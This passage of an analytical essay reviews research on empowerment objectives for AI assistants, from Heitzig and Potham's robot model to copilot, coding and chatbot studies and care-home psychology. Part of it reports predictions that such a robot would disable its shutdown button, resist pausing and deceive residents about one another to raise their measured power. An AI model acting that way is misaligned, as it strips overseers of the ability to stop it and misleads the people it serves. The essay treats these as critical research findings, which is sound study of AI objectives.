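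One difficulty with individual power is that someone has to list the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others. If the list contains forty kinds of tea but only one entry for seeing one's daughter, a well-stocked kitchen will count for more than a visit from her. The designers therefore still have to judge what people in general might want, even though the robot doesn't have to guess what a particular woman wants.

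### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham predict how a robot with this objective would behave. They derive some predictions from very simple models and offer others as plausible guesses. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the approach, calls for independent attempts to find its faults and for tests with real people.

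One prediction is that the robot would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. A robot that maximised formal empowerment would offer as many as it could. If ζ is 2, the best number of options is about *e*^β − 1. For someone with a β of 2, this is about six, but the same model implies that she would end up with the option she wanted only about 60% of the time. For people who choose more carefully, the robot would add options until this figure was close to 50%. Most people would probably rather choose from three cardigans and get the right one. With a higher ζ, the robot would offer fewer options.

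The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one model, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, her capability is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, her capability rises to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it very slightly. So the robot would ask once and then do as she says.

People can plan better if they know what a robot will do, so Heitzig and Potham expect it to make binding promises where it can. They also expect it to follow social norms that help people achieve their goals, and to usually share resources equally.

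Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would end its help for good. The more useful the robot is, the stronger its reason to stop people from turning it off, even temporarily. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot disables the pause button if it expects her to press it more than about one time in eleven.

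It might also deceive people about one another. Suppose every resident would keep the lounge quiet if she thought the others had agreed to, but nobody has agreed. A robot could tell each of them that the others had. The lie would give them all a quieter lounge, and perhaps more power by this measure. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could penalise the robot for giving people false beliefs about each other. They also say it isn't clear whether effects like this are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. The same argument would be a weak defence of a carer who lied to residents for their own good.

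The objective also does little to discourage dependence. If the robot expects always to be available, it has little reason to preserve people's ability to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot assume that, at every step, there is a small chance it will stop working. This gives it a reason to let the woman do her own buttons today, provided its model of her reflects that people lose skills they don't use.

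## Tests of AI assistants

The robot that lets the woman do her own buttons exists only in calculations. Researchers have tested simpler assistants that try to increase a person's influence, but mostly in video games and on programming problems, and often with another program in place of the person. We know more about ordinary chatbots, which people use for many tasks, including math and personal writing. They were not designed to increase empowerment.

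### Landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues first compared an assistant that guesses a person's goal with one that raises her empowerment. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side of her, and the assistant could move the blocks. Over 100 trials, the guessing assistant always got her to her goal if it chose between two possible goals and one was right. It succeeded 55% of the time if neither was right, and 50% if it treated every square as a possible goal. The empowering assistant succeeded every time, but she took 4.8 steps on average with its help, compared with 2.6 when the guessing assistant's two options included her goal. So acting on what someone wants is quicker, provided the assistant has a good idea of what that is.

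Du and colleagues then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A program called a copilot could change the player's commands. It wasn't given the flags' location and had to rely on the player's last 20 commands instead. Only one of the two copilots tested received a bonus for the easily computed substitute for empowerment, the spread of places where the lander might end up. Twenty people played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% of the time with the other.

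The ordinary copilot's poor performance may explain part of this difference. It sometimes swung the lander to the left while the player was steering right. In an earlier test, a simulated pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games by itself, in 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and in 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. Du and colleagues did not compare the human players' results with how well they flew alone, so we can't tell how much either copilot helped them.

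The players also rated both copilots on a seven-point scale. They agreed somewhat more that they had enough control with the empowerment copilot (4.7, compared with 3.6) and somewhat less that it often overrode useful commands (4.5, compared with 5.4). A rating of 4.5 is still on the "agree" side of the scale. With seven questions, differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and the only clear result was that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. Players said it kept the lander steadier but gave them less control over sideways movement, which many people would consider a fair exchange. None of the questions was about autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense.

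When the bonus for keeping options open was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A lander can reach more places from the air than from the ground, so a copilot rewarded mainly for keeping options open has a reason to prevent landing, even though landing is the player's goal.

### A simulated kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tests effective empowerment only with simulated people. In a grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method. In grids with more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

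A second test used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkwardly laid out kitchen. One cook was a program trained to imitate human players, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes for it. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring what the cook wants | Older empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
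| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment did best in every kitchen. In the cramped room, an assistant that acted at random helped more than one that tried to work out what the cook wanted, presumably because acting on a wrong guess is worse than acting without one when the cook and assistant have little room to pass each other.

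In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in an empty pot and then add another. An assistant that aimed only to get the soup made might have first finished a second pot, which was already nearly full. A person might well have liked having the assistant follow their lead, but the cook was simulated, so these tests can show only whether the soup gets made, not whether people would find the assistant considerate or annoying.

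### Suggesting code

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower, the method that trains an assistant to write the predictable part of a program and then stop. They first had a language model act as the programmer on 554 problems. With Google's Gemma 3 27B as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the finished program passed all its tests on 17.6% of problems. The best of the other assistants, some of which wrote a fixed amount each time, reached 7.0%. They did not test the simulated programmer working alone, so it might have done better without either assistant.

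In a later experiment, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, such as tracking a player who walks around a grid with squares of lava. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same Llama model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

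| Measure | Empower | Other assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| People who found it more relevant (not significant) | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

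People preferred Empower, but they rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. They accepted slightly more suggestions from the other assistant, roughly 21 per person compared with 17, because it made so many more. They may have liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less and its suggestions were shorter. An assistant whose suggestions were just as short but stopped at arbitrary points might have pleased them just as much. The simulations give some reason to doubt this, since assistants with short fixed limits solved fewer problems than Empower did.

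In their questionnaire, Ellis and colleagues asked people which assistant was more relevant, which made them delete more and which they would enjoy using. They did not ask whether people felt the program was their own work or that they had made the important decisions, which is what Empower is meant to protect. They also did not report whether either assistant helped people finish the problem.

None of these tests measured people's skill or persistence after the help ended. The coding experiment came close, because everyone spent 25 minutes without an assistant. If those 25 minutes had come last, with a new problem, the experiment could have shown whether people programmed worse or gave up sooner after using each assistant.

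### Effects on bystanders

These tests involved only one person, so they could not show whether helping that person would hurt anyone else. Yang and colleagues added a bystander. They generated 400 five-by-five grids with walls, boxes and two simulated people, each trying to reach their own goals. An assistant moved boxes to help one person, the user, and ignored the interests of the other, the bystander. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and compared it with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 grids and shows how often the bystander lost influence.

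| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any loss of bystanders' influence, however small. An assistant that affected bystanders only by chance could therefore reduce their influence in about half the grids, so the figures near 50% are less alarming than they look. The more extreme results are more informative. When the assistant had no body, the share of grids in which bystanders lost influence fell from 56% to 31% if it was maximising the user's empowerment, but only from 61% to 58% if it was inferring the user's goal.

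An assistant with a body can physically block a bystander. One that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Yang and colleagues also suggest that an assistant able to move any box is less likely to hurt the bystander by accident, because it has more ways to help the user. Even without a body, an assistant could harm the bystander by neglect. In one grid, it left the bystander shut in a corner because the user had no need to go there, whereas an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out.

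Freezing produced the biggest difference. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowering assistant had less reason to do this, because it already modelled the bystander as moving at random. If that explanation is right, the low rate of 27% may be due as much to how the researchers modelled the bystander as to the aim of empowering the user.

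One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user achieved significantly less, much as a care home resident waits longer for breakfast when the carer also has to consider the other residents.

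### Scoring chatbots' replies

The chatbots that most people use serve broader purposes than these experimental assistants, and they help mainly by writing. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored how far chatbots' replies support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. It tested 25 models on 500 messages for each of six behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the messages, and another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

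| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something the assistant needs to know | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
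| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, say, a boyfriend or a financial adviser | 33.0% |

The newest models were much better at asking clarifying questions. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus all scored above 60%, while 12 older models scored under 10%. But the Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24% for maintaining social boundaries, compared with about 90% for the Claude 3.5 models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation.

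Whether a high score is good depends on which behaviour it measures. When a student asked for guidance without the answer, the typical reply still gave the answer at the end, against her request. But when someone asks a chatbot to decide whether she should quit her job, a reply loses points for doing as she asks. Sturgeon and colleagues reason that nobody should rely on current chatbots for such decisions after one message. That is sensible advice, but it is still a judgement about what is good for her, and people can willingly leave a decision to others, as some nursing-home residents do.

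People disagreed about the replies too. When 468 people rated 900 of them, each person's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of everyone else's (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scores from o3 agreed better with the human average (0.58), so the benchmark's scores are at least no more idiosyncratic than a typical person's ratings. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not treat the scores as a target.

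A benchmark of this kind is useful for comparing how chatbots respond to a first message, but it doesn't measure how those responses affect users. A chatbot could get a perfect score for asking clarifying questions that would lead a real user to go back to doing the job herself.

### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use chatbots by studying 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, had other Claude models classify the conversations to protect people's privacy.

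They count a person as disempowered to the extent that she believes false things, makes value judgements that are not really hers, or acts against her own values. This is closer to Ryan and Deci's idea of autonomy than to formal empowerment. Relying on a chatbot or losing a skill doesn't count in itself. For example, someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered on this view.

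Researchers can seldom tell a person's values from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a user handing over personal decisions. Severe potential was rare. Its most common form, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

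In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages for people over 50 to 100 exchanges or more and gave advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users kept returning to ask what to say next. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude wrote, saying things like "it wasn't me". Programmers who accept a line of code don't have this problem, because nobody expects code to express their feelings.

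Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They consider these figures lower bounds, since most people who regret taking advice don't go back and tell the chatbot. But false positives could also inflate rates this low. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that would add 0.05 percentage points, more than either reported rate. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is weak evidence of accuracy on a four-level scale.

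The study also has no comparison group. Someone who asks Claude what to text her boyfriend might otherwise have asked a friend, who could have been just as bossy and less careful. The study can show what kinds of worrying conversations occur and roughly how often, but not whether people would have run their lives better without Claude.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the finding is a concern for companies that train chatbots on such ratings.

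Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that people who took personal problems to chatbots valued their constant availability, their lack of judgement and not burdening anyone. The discussions also included worries about dependency, though people who post about their chatbots on Reddit are unlikely to be typical users.

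### After the help ends

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, directly tested what people can do after AI help ends. In three experiments with 1,222 Americans, they randomly gave some people a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could get it just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

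| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach 3 by asking it for the answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

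That gap is still evidence that people did worse because they had used AI. But the AI may not have damaged an ability they already had, because the others had just practised fractions for ten minutes and many of the AI users had not. The skipping is harder to explain by lack of practice alone. It resembles the behaviour of the children who gave up on a box after an adult took over their puzzles, though these problems, unlike the box, had solutions, so people who gave up lost a chance to succeed. However, the evidence for skipping is less consistent, and in the reading experiment Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

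After the second experiment, people reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who had no assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, so this result doesn't show that hints are harmless. The 12% who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. Having an assistant they didn't use can't have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The same could be true of those who asked for hints, even though the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

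An experiment that assigns people to answers or hints avoids this problem. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with high school students practising maths. As Liu and colleagues describe it, students who had practised with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, and a version that guided students instead of simply answering reduced the harm but did not remove it. This experiment is better evidence for hints than people's own choices are, and it measured what students learned, whereas the experiments on Dutch children mainly measured how help made them feel.

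Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed lasting losses. *AIED's Unfinished Mission (2026)*, a position paper on AI in education, describes research by Fan and colleagues in which students using ChatGPT did less of their own planning and checking. It also describes a later study by Xu and colleagues in which prompts to reflect helped restore these habits.

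The same paper warns of an "autonomy paradox", in which AI feels empowering while making people dependent on it. The experiments by Liu and colleagues can't confirm this, because their reported results cover what people solved and skipped, not how free or capable they felt. But the experiments do suggest a problem for assistants like Empower, which learn to write whatever is predictable. Once a student has typed "5/6 − 1/3 =", the answer is predictable, so such an assistant could write it for them.

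## Applying the empowerment measure to the studies of human help

A student who lets an assistant type the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 loses no formal empowerment, because she could still have typed any number. She also loses none if she then gives up sooner on the next problem, as some people did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, because she could have kept trying.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares a good assistant to a good parent, who enables a child to make decisions that matter instead of prescribing the best outcome. Psychologists have studied parents, teachers and carers for decades, but the papers that propose empowerment as a goal for assistants mostly don't check it against this research. The comparison here therefore has to rely on reasoning from the definitions. The worked numbers are invented, and arguments without a named source are inferences, not published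 results.

*How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on what agency and autonomy mean for people who use computers. Of these, 159 dealt with whether people cause what happens, by acting or deciding, but only 54 with whether what happens fits their values or shapes who they are. Formal empowerment is entirely about causing things, whereas Ryan and Deci's autonomy is mainly about acting in line with one's values. The two should therefore agree when help takes away a person's influence, but may disagree when it does anything else.

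### When nothing a person does matters

When the carer dresses everyone at 8:15, the contingency between the woman's efforts and being dressed is zero. Her formal empowerment over being dressed is also zero, unless she can change the result in some other way, such as by sending him away. With two actions and two outcomes, contingency is zero exactly when formal empowerment is zero, because an observer can't learn anything about what she did from a result that was equally likely either way.

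A measure of outcomes alone would miss this, because she still ends up wearing her cardigan. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that someone can lose influence without any outcome becoming impossible, if her different actions now lead to the same result. Taking over therefore rightly scores badly on the empowerment measure.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites Seligman's research on helplessness as a related idea, and summarises it as showing that people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none. This summary is slightly odd, because Seligman's dogs were remarkable for giving up on escape even when they could escape. Formal empowerment does not capture that behaviour.

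Even where the measures agree, they differ in two smaller ways. First, contingency has a direction, which formal empowerment lacks. Using the earlier figures of 80% and 20%, the carer who chats more often when the woman waits to be dressed gives her about 0.28 bits of influence over whether she gets company. She would still have 0.28 bits if he instead chatted more often when she started to dress herself.

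Formal empowerment also ignores whether the outcome is good or bad. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes an empowerment-seeking agent as pursuing control over outcomes whether or not they are rewarding. A shock that a dog can't stop and a breakfast that always arrives both score zero, though the evidence of harm is much stronger for uncontrollable shocks. A designer could add a penalty for unpleasant events, as Du and colleagues did for collisions, but would then have to decide what a resident finds unpleasant.

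### People who have stopped trying

Suppose a woman's carer always takes over when she is getting dressed, and after a year a new carer gives her time to do it herself. Her formal empowerment recovers fully on the new carer's first morning, because she could now do up her buttons if she tried. An assistant that maximises formal empowerment would have no further reason to help her, even if she has learned not to try.

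Effective empowerment seems to fix this, because it measures the influence people have through what they actually do. It is zero if she sits and waits every morning. But it is also zero for a contented woman who always chooses the blue cardigan, and for one who is glad to let the carer dress her. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026, in *Active Inference*) call a similar quantity "actual empowerment" and illustrate the problem with a footballer in front of an open goal. He could kick the ball anywhere, but because he wants to score, his actual empowerment is small, even though he is well placed to do so.

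Effective empowerment is also a poor guide to what the assistant should do next. As long as the woman does the same thing every morning, her score stays at zero however the assistant rearranges the room. The score rises only when she starts to vary what she does, and even variety with no purpose would count. The assistant could raise it by encouraging her to try a button, but also by pestering her until she sometimes got up and left.

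Wilson and colleagues also distinguish objective empowerment, which is based on the real effects of a person's actions, from subjective empowerment, which is based on the effects she believes they have. This distinction fits helplessness better, because a helpless woman has high objective but low subjective empowerment, while a contented one is high in both. An assistant could look for a gap between a person's objective and subjective empowerment.

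An AI should not simply try to raise a person's subjective empowerment, though, because the easiest way to do that may be to mislead her. The students with a button they never pressed coped better with noise merely because they thought they could stop it. Bennett and colleagues describe experiments in which an electrical current moved people's muscles before they could respond on their own. Delaying the current slightly made people feel more strongly that the movement was their own, although the machine still caused it.

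One way around this is to score the lower of the control she has and the control she thinks she has. The assistant would then gain nothing by lying to her, or by giving her control without telling her. But it would have to find out what she believes, and a resident afraid of seeming to whine may say everything is fine.

I think Heitzig and Potham offer the best fix. Their measure is how likely a person would be to achieve a goal if she had it. The contented woman would do up her own buttons if she wanted to, so her score stays high. The helpless woman would sit and wait even if she wanted to dress herself, so her score is low. Psychologists draw this same distinction, which neither formal nor effective empowerment captures.

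The difficulty is that nobody has seen what either woman would do if she wanted something else. A carer could find out by offering each woman a cardigan she can manage herself and waiting. The robot would rely on a model of human behaviour, perhaps one learned from records of other residents. If those residents lived in homes where staff took over, the model would predict that old women don't try, and so that waiting for this one would be a waste of time. That prediction would match the low expectations that Baltes suspected in carers.

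### Ten days with a thermostat

A person's skills raise a different problem because they change over time. Suppose a woman's thermostat has a confusing dial. Whether she wants her room warmer or cooler, she gets what she wants 75% of the time. An obedient helper sets the dial as she asks, so she gets what she wants every time while the helper is there. A teacher instead spends the first day explaining the dial, and her success rate stays at 75% that day. After the teacher leaves, she succeeds 90% of the time.

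To calculate her formal empowerment, we have to decide whether her mistakes are part of her action or part of the world. If her action is how she turns the dial, she already has a full bit of empowerment, because she could turn it correctly, and neither helper adds any. In the table, her action is instead her decision, and her fingers and her understanding of the dial are part of the world.

| Help | First day | Each later day | Total over ten days |
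|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Obedient helper, leaves after one day | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Teacher, leaves after one day | 0.19 bits | 0.53 bits | 5.0 bits |
| Obedient helper, stays | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10 bits |

The teacher does nearly twice as much good as the obedient helper if the helper leaves after a day, but only half as much if the helper stays. The helper behaves the same way on the first day in both cases, and it overtakes the teacher if it stays for four days. An assistant that maximises this total will therefore teach or obey depending on how long its designers assume it will stay.

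Other versions of the measure still have a crossing point, but at a different place. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra weight to periods of low power, which favours the teacher. With ζ set to 2, the other weights set to 1 and no discounting, the obedient helper would have to stay seven days.

#### Residents whose visits stopped

Schulz's residents resemble the woman whose obedient helper leaves. The table shows a modest gain from such help, 2.7 bits compared with 1.9 for no help. But the residents who had benefited from the visits declined sharply once the visits stopped.

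The arithmetic misses this because it assumes that the woman goes back to succeeding 75% of the time. If losing her helper lowered that to less than about 68%, she would have been better off never having one. The measure can represent this harm only if somebody already knows about it and has put it in the model. Schulz and Hanusa discovered the harm by following residents for three and a half years.

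Schulz's other finding is harder to explain with formal empowerment: residents did about as well when they knew when the student was coming but had no influence over the visit. Heitzig and Potham's measure can account for this because it allows for what people expect, which is also why their robot would make promises. A robot that maximised formal empowerment would have no reason to make any. The nursing-home evidence favours their measure on this point, but only weakly, because the groups were small.

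#### Planning for the helper to fail

Heitzig and Potham address dependence by making the robot assume that it might stop working at any step. How much this achieves depends on the assumed chance of failure and how far ahead the designers look. In the thermostat example, teaching becomes the better choice over ten days only if the helper assumes a chance of about 25% each day that it will stop working. If the chance is 1% a day, teaching is better only if the designers look more than about 210 days ahead.

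Including the loss of skill in the calculation also helps. Suppose four days without touching the dial reduce her success rate from 75% to 60%. An obedient helper that leaves after those four days scores 4.2 bits instead of 5.1, so the teacher scores higher again.

But looking further ahead isn't always safer. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proves that an adviser rewarded for approval but not for empowerment can do best by just answering questions when the relationship is short, and by encouraging reliance when it is long.

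Planning for failure also has a disadvantage for the woman. If the helper stays, a day of teaching leaves her with 0.8 bits less empowerment than a day of obedience would have, and her room is cold. She may or may not think this is worthwhile, and the calculation doesn't include her opinion. The residents who had happily stopped preparing food presumably wouldn't have wanted a carer who kept teaching them to cook in case he resigned.

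### Pressure that leaves every option open

Formal empowerment deals fairly well with threats. Suppose a woman can get dressed or stay in her nightdress, and can have breakfast or skip it, in any combination. She has four possible outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment. If the carer says there is no breakfast until she is dressed, she can no longer eat in her nightdress, and the three remaining outcomes give her about 1.58 bits. Formal empowerment is a better guide here than the contingency between dressing and breakfast, which would rise to 1 even though she has fewer options.

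If the carer instead uses guilt, saying, "Most ladies like to look nice for breakfast, don't they?", the woman can still do all four things. Her formal empowerment is still 2 bits, even if she now feels she has no choice.

Counting her feelings as part of the outcome doesn't solve this. She used to feel comfortable eating in her nightdress and now she would feel ashamed, so one outcome has replaced another and there are still four. The score would fall only if the designers gave comfort more weight than shame, which is sensible but has nothing to do with influence.

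Effective empowerment would fall if guilt made her dress every morning. But it would fall just as far if the carer had explained that the dining room is cold and she had agreed that she needed a cardigan, because good reasons and pressure both make people more predictable. Giving reasons is among the first things Reeve would advise the carer to do, but an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have grounds to avoid it.

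Some researchers who study AI assistants include the person's values in the definition instead. Sturgeon and colleagues draw on a theory of agency in which a spasm caused by Parkinson's disease is not an action, because nothing the person values drives it. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an AI assistant subtly pressures someone who cares about a local forest into putting economic needs first. She can still write to the planners, perhaps very effectively, but Sharma and colleagues would call her disempowered because the judgement isn't really hers.

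Designers could restrict how an assistant may influence people instead of changing the measure. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) uses self-determination theory to propose such rules for assistants in virtual and augmented reality. The assistant should be open about its aims and its uncertainty, reduce its help as the person's skill grows, and let her refuse or reverse anything it does. Piumsomboon argues that the right to refuse protects people against pressure because it always gives them a way out.

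I am not convinced that being able to refuse is enough. The woman could refuse the carer who mentions what most ladies like, but refusing would make her feel bad. One of Piumsomboon's own examples is a calendar that highlights a person's rest days and asks for confirmation before she schedules anything on them. This is considerate if she asked for it, but it could feel like nagging if her employer or husband set it up, even though the screen would look the same.

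To prevent pressure, an assistant would therefore have to recognise it from the words used, the history between the people involved and what bothers this particular person. Trained observers find that hard, and in the survey of Korean adolescents the same words felt more controlling to some than to others. Empowerment appealed to designers partly because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

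### Willing helpers, and company

Heitzig and Potham's measure leaves out the helper's motive, because they require a person's capability to depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. Two helpers who do the same things with the same results therefore get the same score, even if one is glad to help and the other resents it.

This may matter less than it seems. When Takebe and Murata kept the help identical and changed only the supposed motive, they found no difference on average. In Weinstein and Ryan's study, the willing helpers also gave more answers, and the measure can count that extra help. A reluctant helper may also quit sooner, which would show up in the measure over a long enough period.

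But people learn from a helper's manner what he thinks of them. The stroke patients who felt overprotected were those whose relatives resented them, however much help they got. Under the empowerment measure, this resentment counts as a harm only if it reduces a patient's influence, for instance because she stops asking for things. If she keeps asking a carer who sighs at her every time, she keeps all her influence, and the measure shows no harm.

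Companionship raises a similar problem. A visitor whom a resident can't summon or send away adds nothing directly to her formal empowerment, even if she is pleased to see him. Self-determination theory treats relatedness as a need, but the empowerment measure counts it only to the extent that she can control whether she has it. A designer could reward the assistant separately for keeping people company or getting others to visit, but would then have to decide how much weight to give a visit relative to empowerment, which is measured in bits.

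### Hints nobody asked for

Information generally raises empowerment. Wilson and colleagues show this with a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze that has cheese at one end and a shock at the other. The animal can go left, go right or look at a cue that tells it where the cheese is. Before it looks, the results of going left and right are equally uncertain, so the two count as one option. Looking at the cue is a second option, so the animal has 1 bit of empowerment. After it looks, all three actions have different, predictable results, and its empowerment rises to about 1.58 bits.

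A hint about buttons works like the cue. Someone who makes the best possible use of information can always ignore a bad hint, so a hint by itself can never reduce her formal empowerment. An assistant that maximises her formal empowerment would have no reason to withhold hints.

The results from the Dutch children suggest otherwise, since unrequested hints seemed to make them less confident and less willing to try hard puzzles. The natural response is to include this effect in the model. A child who avoids hard puzzles learns less and can do less later, so the model would count that loss against the hint. Sturgeon and colleagues already connect learning with formal empowerment, arguing that people who learn are better able to shape their future.

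The designers would then have to estimate how much a hint discourages people. The Dutch experiments had inconsistent results even for children. If the designers' estimate is slightly too low, the assistant will interrupt an old woman with advice every morning as she dresses. It would be simpler to have it wait until she asks or is plainly stuck, but that rule comes from knowledge about people rather than from the measure. Heitzig and Potham's robot sometimes asks before acting, but only to check that the person meant an order they have already given.

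### Options nobody wants

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* argues that an agent that seeks out controllable relations, whether or not they are rewarding now, will discover the ones most likely to be useful for many later goals. It also reports that both children and adults are sensitive to how controllable things are. The argument gives a robot some reason to prefer a lamp with 1,024 colours to four useful buttons. It is also a good reason to give a child a box of switches, but a weaker reason to offer three cardigans to an eighty-five-year-old who has worn the blue one for years.

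Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the outcomes that an agent has preferences about. A standard version of their maze distinguishes 24 observations, so every action had distinct results and the animal's empowerment was at its maximum before it had learned anything. They got a useful answer only after simplifying the maze. Someone designing an assistant for a nursing home would also have to choose which of all the possible outcomes in the building to count.

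Heitzig and Potham mention that the robot could do this by degrees. It could give more weight to the goals the person seems likely to have than to other possible goals, and adjust the weights as it learns about her.

Suppose a woman has four cardigans and wears the blue one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If all goals count equally, losing the other three reduces her power by 2 bits. If the weights match how often she wears each one, the loss is only about 0.23 bits, and if the robot is 99% sure she wants the blue one, it is about 0.01 bits. The robot then has almost no reason to avoid giving the other three away. It is relying on a guess about what she wants, which is the weakness that empowerment was meant to avoid.

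The best approach is probably a compromise in which the robot uses weights but never lets any fall below a minimum, so that it keeps some unlikely options open. Someone would still have to choose that minimum, which would determine how much clutter a person must tolerate in case she later wants a change.

### Dependence that a person chooses

The empowerment measure handles one kind of chosen dependence very well. A woman whose carer does up her buttons whenever she asks has full influence over whether they are done up, so she scores fully on the measure in this respect. Baltes's observers would have recorded her as dependent, and the New Zealand trial would have aimed to strengthen her until she could manage alone. On this point, the measure is closer to Ryan and Deci's view than much of the care research is.

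Handing over a decision is harder to assess. Suppose she tells an assistant to choose her clothes from now on and stop asking. If she can cancel this at any time, her formal empowerment hardly changes, since she could still wear anything she likes. A defender of the measure could reasonably say that a sensible friend would also let her delegate and make sure she can change her mind.

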